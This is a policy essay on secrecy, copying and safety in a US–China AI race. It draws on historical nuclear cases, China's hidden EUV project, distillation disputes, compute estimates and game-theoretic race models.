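Compton's argument rested entirely on what the Americans themselves had learned, so it would have applied even if no German physicist had been working on a bomb. As the Americans became more confident that they could build a bomb, they became more afraid that the Germans were already building one. Groves's caution made this error harder to correct, because he treated the lack of evidence for a German bomb as only weak evidence against one. Similarly, if an American lab found a much faster way for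 AI to improve itself, its staff might reasonably wonder whether a Chinese lab had found it too, and their own success would make them more anxious.

Some people also stood to gain from the fear. Wellerstein thinks Compton was sincere, but notes that the German threat supported Compton's case for speeding up his own programme.

The original decision was still reasonable. Until 1942 the two countries were in similar positions, and if the Allies had dismissed a real German bomb, they might have lost London. German officials made the opposite mistake by deciding that nobody could build a bomb during the war. Captured German physicists didn't believe the news of Hiroshima at first, and Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante in America had been bluffing.

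### China's hidden chip machine

The best-documented recent case of a secret Chinese technology project concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the tiny circuits of advanced chips on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier, and each machine costs around $250 million. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there.

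In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that China had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The government ran the project as part of a semiconductor strategy under Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi. The electronics company Huawei coordinated companies and state research institutes employing thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefed senior leaders on progress.

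The core of the team consisted of former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired and born in China. One recruit was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognised old colleagues who were also using false names, and his employers told him to call them by those names at work. Nobody outside was allowed to know what they were building or even that they were there. Huawei kept its semiconductor teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing, and restricted phones for the most sensitive work. Staff often slept on site during the week. The project took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that disguised the real buyer.

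The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters published its report. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main difficulty was precision optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

The public learned all this because people who knew about the project talked to Reuters. Two sources gave most of the account and others confirmed parts of it, all anonymously. The Chinese government and Huawei didn't respond to questions. Reuters could check some of the background against patents, recruitment notices and policy documents, but the evidence for the false names and the prototype comes only from the sources. ASML's chief executive said as late as April 2025, when the prototype already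 existed, that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Western intelligence agencies may have known more.

The secrecy was also incomplete from the start. China had publicly announced that it wanted to make its own advanced chips, and a state institute working on the machine's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. But China hid the prototype and the people building it. This fits a fear of embargoes, because if the Dutch had known who was in Shenzhen and where the parts came from, they could have tried to stop both.

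Less than a year later, the Chinese industry was advertising its progress. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company, showed a prototype light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype's reported performance was far below what a chip factory needs, according to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

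Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist whom Jo interviewed, thinks the announcements may be partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, points to the need to show results and attract funding. Both reasons for openness would also apply to AI. A country can hide a project while it is vulnerable and boast about it once it has results.

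As with the EUV project, a government could put a large company in charge of an AI project, recruit people who had worked for the leading foreign company, and copy a technology that others had already shown to be possible. But a chip machine has to make chips in large numbers before it matters, which gives rivals time to notice and respond, whereas a new AI system could start work as soon as its training ended. The AI project would also be harder to conceal during construction, because it would need a huge supply of chips and electricity, while the EUV prototype fits in one building.

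If the EUV project succeeds, it could also make a secret AI project easier, because foreign governments would have no sales records for chips that China made on its own machines. The project is still some way from success. The prototype had produced no chips by August 2026, and China's output of lithography machines was stuck at about five a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

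### Is there a secret superintelligence project?

No public evidence shows that the United States or China has a secret project to build superintelligence. American officials have talked openly about a national effort. Gibbons notes that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The unreleased American models that have caused the most concern belong to private companies, and the public knows they exist.

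China's hidden EUV project shows that its government can keep a large technical effort out of the news, but this is not evidence of a hidden AI project. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese state is directing a push for AGI. It relies on policy documents and the behaviour of companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive has called AGI "a certainty". Even if this reading is right, Beijing is not hiding its ambition to build AGI.

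It is unclear how committed Beijing is to building AGI. China's top leaders first used the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, in 2023, but the sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a written debate about China's intentions, points out that it can also mean "general-purpose AI". CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't yet guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley.

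## How far can a rival get by copying published ideas and existing models?

A rival can come close to the leader by copying, but copying alone is unlikely to put it ahead. Published methods, other companies' models and recruited staff can save it years of research. But they don't supply chips, and a rival with few chips will train smaller models, test fewer ideas and run fewer copies of whatever it obtains. The strongest American models are also now unreleased, so a rival can copy them only with the help of spies, former staff or rumours.

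### What each route transfers

A rival can learn ideas from published papers. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But a paper usually leaves out the training data, the failed attempts and the small engineering decisions that keep a run on thousands of chips from crashing. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 study, argued that much of what the designers knew was tacit, meaning they had learned it by doing the work and couldn't easily write it down. Much of what people know about training frontier models is probably tacit too.

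A rival can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it or train it further without the developer knowing. But the rival gets only what the developer chose to release, which rarely includes the training data, so it can't easily repeat the training process with improvements. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) found open releases more common among Chinese companies than American ones, so Americans have a lot to gain from using open models. Cutting off Chinese models would deny Western firms cheap AI, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), and most American AI labs signed an open letter in July 2026 making similar points. The supply of Chinese open models may shrink anyway. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter limits on China's access to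 chips and models, observes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

Through distillation, a developer can transfer some of a stronger model's skills to its own. It puts questions to the stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could get repeated use out of one expensive query. The new model improves at the kinds of task in the examples but doesn't gain all of the stronger model's abilities.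 Developers can also distil only models they can query, so they can't distil those that American labs keep for internal deployment.

Staff who join a rival bring tacit knowledge, including which approaches their old employer tried and abandoned. That knowledge goes out of date as the old employer develops new methods. Some staff also take documents. According to Recorded Future, a South Korean court in 2024 convicted a former employee of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix who had printed confidential manufacturing documents, probably to help in a new job at Huawei.

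Spies can steal methods or weights. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputers. Those secrets would help a rival train its own large models but would not give it a model. Stolen weights immediately give the thief all of the model's capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to keep determined states out.

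A thief who has only a model's weights still doesn't know how to make the next model. That used to be a serious limitation, but it matters less as models get better at AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to help develop its successor.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union used several of these routes at once to build its first atomic bomb. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, looked through the foreign physics journals at the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how others had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on nuclear fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

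Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have made much difference. Soviet spies had already obtained a secret 1941 British report that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible.

The best-known spy inside the Manhattan Project was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American one.

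On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government also released an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report left out the bomb's design, but it explained in general terms how the Americans had separated uranium and produced plutonium, and which methods had worked. The Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of a translation. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin stresses how useful the report was, since a whole industry could read it while only a few people could see what the spies had sent.

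The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that some products of fission "poison" a reactor by absorbing neutrons. A later American edition left this out, but the Soviet translation included it, which suggests that somebody in Moscow had compared the two editions and that the cut had drawn attention to what it was meant to hide.

David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without intelligence the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so spying saved it two or three years. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress estimated that spying had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Both are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but both imply that Soviet physicists would have built a bomb before long without the spies.

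A lack of materials slowed the Soviet bomb project more than a lack of ideas did. The project had very little uranium at the end of the war. In 1945 a Soviet team found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, later said this had saved about a year. The entire espionage effort saved perhaps twice as much time. Even with the American design, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after Stalin made it a top priority in August 1945, because it had to build the mines, reactors and chemical plants itself.

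Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium, since a state needs them and can't get them by copying information. But Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of the bomb, while someone who steals a model's weights has a working model. A successful theft could therefore save far more time in AI than it did in the 1940s, if the thief already had enough chips.

### DeepSeek's R1 and how the West misread it

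In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history. The press wrote of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and the most alarmed commentators thought China was "leapfrogging" the United States, according to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*.

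R1 showed that China was catching up with the United States, not overtaking it. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and had announced a better model, o3, in December. The low figure that frightened investors, $5.6 million, was also misleading. It covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

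Some people also saw more government direction than the evidence supported. Three other Chinese labs announced strong models about the same time, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says the government probably orchestrated the releases. That is possible, but Lunar New Year was about to begin, and companies in many industries hurry to launch products before a holiday.

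Recorded Future prefers a comparison with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs disproved it in 1961. Lyndon Johnson admitted a few years later that the country had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". In 2025, Recorded Future thought that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that fear of them was probably helping to raise American spending on AI.

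It isn't clear how much of R1 was copied. According to Just Security, White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's security researchers had seen people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. In comments to reviewers published with its 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a description of its training, which allowed American labs to copy it.

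### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The US agencies say these companies have collected billions of tokens (short fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams. When a developer blocked one channel, their software switched to another.

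China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had been more conciliatory at private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports. A commentary from Fudan University describes the dispute as a new round of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

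Distillation is common and legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. It is fairly well established that Chinese labs have done a lot of it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents and found distillation described in the labs' own papers and patents. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters found that military researchers had also used American models' output.

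People disagree much more about how important distillation is. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it is the "critical core" of these companies' work. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

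Distillation is probably one cause among several. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even ten billion tokens of output from American models would be less than a thousandth of that, so most of the information in the model must have come from elsewhere. Distillation probably matters more in post-training, where a small number of good examples can make a big difference to how well a model reasons or writes software.

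The agencies' account of DeepSeek also contains dates that can't be right as printed. It lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

American officials tend to assume that distillation keeps China permanently behind. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on distillation could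 leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A developer that copies other models can sometimes match or surpass them. It can distil the best skills of several American models into one, then improve that model through reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answers, which doesn't require another model to copy. The German broadcaster DW reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests in July 2026. The American agencies say Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable 5's output.

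In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved to block chip smuggling, chip rentals abroad and distillation at the same time, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which of the three had helped them most.

### Why compute limits a copier

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then combined this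 with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

The table compares Colossus 2 with Horinger now, with Epoch AI's projection of Horinger for early 2028 (from *Huawei Horinger*), and with an imaginary site holding every 910C chip Huawei had sold by March 2026. The 910C was Huawei's main AI chip in that period, and each is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100.

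| Site | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 today |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 7% |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 12% |
| All 907,000 Huawei 910C chips sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 | about 60% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1.1 million | 100% |

So even if Beijing had seized all those chips for a secret project, it would have had less compute than one American company has at one site. It could have added about 600,000 older Huawei chips and whatever Nvidia chips it could find.

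If China stole the weights of the best American model, both countries would have equally capable AI, but an American lab with 14 times the compute could run 14 copies for every Chinese one. If the copies were doing AI research, the lab would also have 14 times as many chips to test their ideas on. It wouldn't progress 14 times as fast, because researchers run out of easy discoveries, but it would very likely build the next model first.

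The gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia may grow. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A large part of the problem is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly and which China can't yet make in quantity. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will be able to supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

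Chinese companies can also use American chips, not just Huawei's. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which Anthropic says is possible because the export rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. American prosecutors have also charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Rented chips would be a poor choice for a secret national project, and smuggled ones a better choice, because a foreign owner could see how heavily the rented chips were being used and could switch them off.

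### How better algorithms loosen the limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), also at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, overcoming a fourteenfold disadvantage takes nearly four halvings, or about two and a half years. A rival that learned of every improvement could then train a model as good as today's best with one-fourteenth of the compute and no additional chips.

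The leader would have used the same improvements to get further ahead. Anthropic therefore calls algorithmic progress a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. It adds that labs need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants stricter export controls, but its reasoning here is sound, because if an idea doubles what everyone can do with their chips, the ratio between the two countries stays the same.

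But some dangers depend on what a model can do, not on who is ahead. A model that can break into a power grid can do so even if a rival country has a better model. The same might be true of a model good enough to start an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms let a country with few chips reach capabilities like these too, perhaps only a couple of years after the leader.

The eight-month figure may also overstate how much a copier gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the largest gains appear only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, a developer with few chips benefits less from what the leader publishes, though DeepSeek's success with limited hardware suggests that such a developer still benefits a good deal.

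### Knowing that something is possible

A rumour can help a rival even if it contains no technical information. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI had recently begun training a new internal model that was unusually good at mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that within days the company had set the model to work on all the problems still open.

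OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, in groups that could exchange messages. It gave them some easier problems as practice, including one about the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity, were the most promising target, and moved agents over from the other problems. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

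But the rumour was wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI had gone far beyond the rival result it was trying to match, and learned this only when it contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had heard about the pair's method, and not just a rumour of their success, before it wrote its prompt. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before they published it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the two approaches appear to be different, although the company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, the episode is partly a case of copied methods. OpenAI might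 have tried the problems anyway, since it had a powerful new model to test, but Altman said that the rumours had prompted the effort: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

A rival that learns something works knows where to put its people and chips, and no longer has to fear spending a fortune on something impossible. Such news may also have helped DeepSeek. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but by releasing the model it showed that training a model to reason at length worked very well, and R1 followed four months later. OpenAI could respond in five days because it already had the model and the chips. A Chinese lab that heard the same rumour might have been just as interested but unable to act on it.

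Announcing a danger can have the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. A Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening" its swords while the other side had a machine gun. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) builds a formal model of such warnings, but notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

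### What openness costs and what it offers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the main trade-off between openness and safety in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to a year making its system safe and still finish first. If it publishes its code and methods, the rival might close the gap to a month, leaving the developer only a month for extra caution. In the worst case, no developer can win the race while using a safety method that slows it down at all or makes its system less capable.

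Openness spreads the benefits of AI faster and makes it less likely that a small group will keep them for itself. It also lets outsiders help with safety and judge what a project is trying to do. Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques and goals seemed good to him in both the short and the long run. He also thought it seemed good in the short run to share code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities, but that doing so could make the race closer just as advanced AI was about to arrive.

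He assumes that a leader with time to spare would use it for safety, which is far from certain. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months would avoid a close race and leave more room for precautions. A lead that large could also frighten China into a secret crash programme. Openness helps a rival catch up only as far as the rival's compute allows, so American labs could publish quite a lot and still keep some of their lead.

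### Would it help to stop publishing?

Withholding one important result can hinder a rival. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy delayed them, since some German scientists understood the problem with impurities.

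Stopping publication altogether is more likely to attract attention. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, so Flyorov could hardly miss it when they stopped. The leading American AI companies have kept most of their training methods secret for several years, so a Chinese analyst would learn little from another month without a paper. The analyst would learn much more if a lab that had always published suddenly stopped, or if many well-known researchers stopped at the same time. A government that wanted to hide a breakthrough would do better to let its researchers keep publishing ordinary work and hold back only the important result.

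The United States would also lose a lot if both countries stopped publishing. Between 2021 and 2024, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 643 papers with authors from Tsinghua University and 458 with authors from Peking University, according to Recorded Future. American labs read those papers, and Western analysts use them to judge how far Chinese research has advanced. Without them, analysts would have to guess, and frightened people tend to overestimate a rival's progress.

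## What do mathematical models say about secrecy and safety in a race?

In mathematical models of a race, secrecy can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on what the rivals hide. Two rivals who are nearly tied may take more precautions if neither knows how close the other is. But if they have agreed to slow down, hiding their progress makes the agreement harder to keep, because each could build a lead before the other noticed.

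The numbers in these models are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a government minds losing or how much faster it develops AI by cutting precautions. The models are mainly useful for seeing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) proposed a simple model that later researchers have built on. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much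 the team minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − d, so winning is worth just under s − d to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains by overtaking if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. So the leader can choose a safety level of up to d/e, or complete safety if d is at least as large as e, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

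With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With e = 0.6, that level rises to 0.5. The laggard would then have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to win, which is no better than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.32 it would get by losing.

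Copying makes this race more dangerous by shrinking the lead. If the laggard in the second example gains 0.2 in capability from published papers or stolen files, the lead falls to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls to about 0.17. The chance of disaster then rises from 50 to 83 percent.

Making defeat less painful increases safety in the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If both teams pledged 40 percent, and valued those causes as highly as their own winnings, e, which measures how much a team minds losing, would in effect fall from 1 to 0.6. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. However, the winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

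Governments have no court that could enforce such a promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a sometimes self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. In 2013 they thought the first was close to the truth, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true of today's leading labs, which can test their powerful unreleased models.

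Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A team that knows only its own capability will choose a safety level equal to half of it, so weaker teams take more risk. If the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If both capabilities become public, the stronger team learns that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent.

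Making capabilities public improves safety when the teams are far apart. If a team with a capability of 1.6 learns that its rival is at 0.2, it can take every safety precaution without being overtaken.

The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. When the highest possible capability is large, a team gains relatively little by skipping precautions.

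| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. Each team then has an equal chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting its precautions would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway.

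Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or both teams' capabilities depends on the model's other parameters. If each team knows only its own, there is a serious risk only when both are weak, because a strong team would win and would be careful. If both capabilities are public, there is a serious risk whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. Doubling the range from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter when teams know only their own capability, but only to about half when both are public. With less enmity and a narrow range, as in the last row, it is safer for both capabilities to be public.

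### When a state misjudges its lead

In each of the paper's three situations, both teams have the same kind of information. A race between an open country and a secret project differs because researchers in the secret project can read the open country's papers without revealing their own work.

In the earlier example, with e = 0.6, suppose an open country thinks it is ahead by 0.3 and so chooses safety of 0.5, but a hidden project is only 0.1 behind. The hidden project can win by choosing safety of just under 0.4. Winning this way is worth twice as much to it as losing, so it does, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the open country had known the true gap, it would have cut its safety to 0.17 and won, with an 83 percent chance of disaster. So here secrecy makes disaster less likely but gives victory to the country that hid its project.

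The opposite mistake, fearing a close rival that doesn't exist, makes disaster more likely. If the open country is ahead by 0.3 but suspects a hidden project is only 0.1 behind, it cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 83 percent. The United States made this kind of mistake when it feared a German bomb.

A government that knows secret projects are possible would be harder to fool, but it would cut some of its precautions in case a rival had one, even when none existed.

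### How luck changes the answer

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team with a lower score can still win. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1, 82 percent when m is 5 and 95 percent when m is 10.

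When m is low, cutting precautions adds little to a team's chance of winning, so both sides stay careful. Publicity tends to help in this case because it stops weak teams that are behind from taking large risks. When m is high and the two sides are hostile, publicity can do more harm than good, because teams that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the paper's main illustration, publicity changes from helpful to harmful when m is about 6.

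The paper compares the model with four historical cases, and the fit is mixed. Sputnik is its example of a close, public race. The launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not been pushing. The first American satellite followed four months later, after a failed attempt in December. This response fits the prediction that publicity in a close race leads to haste, although launching satellites endangered very few people.

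The paper's example of secrecy preventing a race is South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons programme, had six bombs by 1990, and dismantled them without setting off a race. But South Africa wasn't competing with a country at a similar stage, so the case is weak evidence about two superpowers. The paper's example of a large, publicly known gap is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil decided that a nuclear race would be futile.

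The remaining case is the missile race of the "missile gap" years, when Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States rushed to build missiles because it believed it was behind and had no reliable information, and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the United States knew it was ahead, so a lack of information can't explain it.

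Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. AI could follow the same pattern. If a small lead in self-improving AI would quickly become a large one, publicity about a close race would be most dangerous near the end. Leaders who wrongly believed the race was near its end would also cut precautions.

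Two refinements to these models increase the predicted risk. First, a large gap reassures the leader only if the laggard gives up, and a laggard that is very hostile to the leader may gamble instead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Second, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's own tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This case is probably closer to AI, since the United States and China will both run powerful models whoever is first.

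### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in these models choose their safety level once, whereas governments can change their policies every month, and each can threaten to speed up if the other does.

In Abraham and colleagues' extension of their RAND model, the two countries choose in each round whether to race or hold back, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, they collect smaller rewards from ordinary progress. Both agree to hold back, but if either one races, both race from then on.

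With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round without AGI, both countries get 1 if they hold back and 0.5 if they race, while a country that races alone gets 1.5 and the other gets 0. The threat of punishment then keeps both countries to the agreement as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. Above that, a country has too much to gain by racing immediately, and AGI is too likely to arrive before the other country can punish it. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when restraint matters most.

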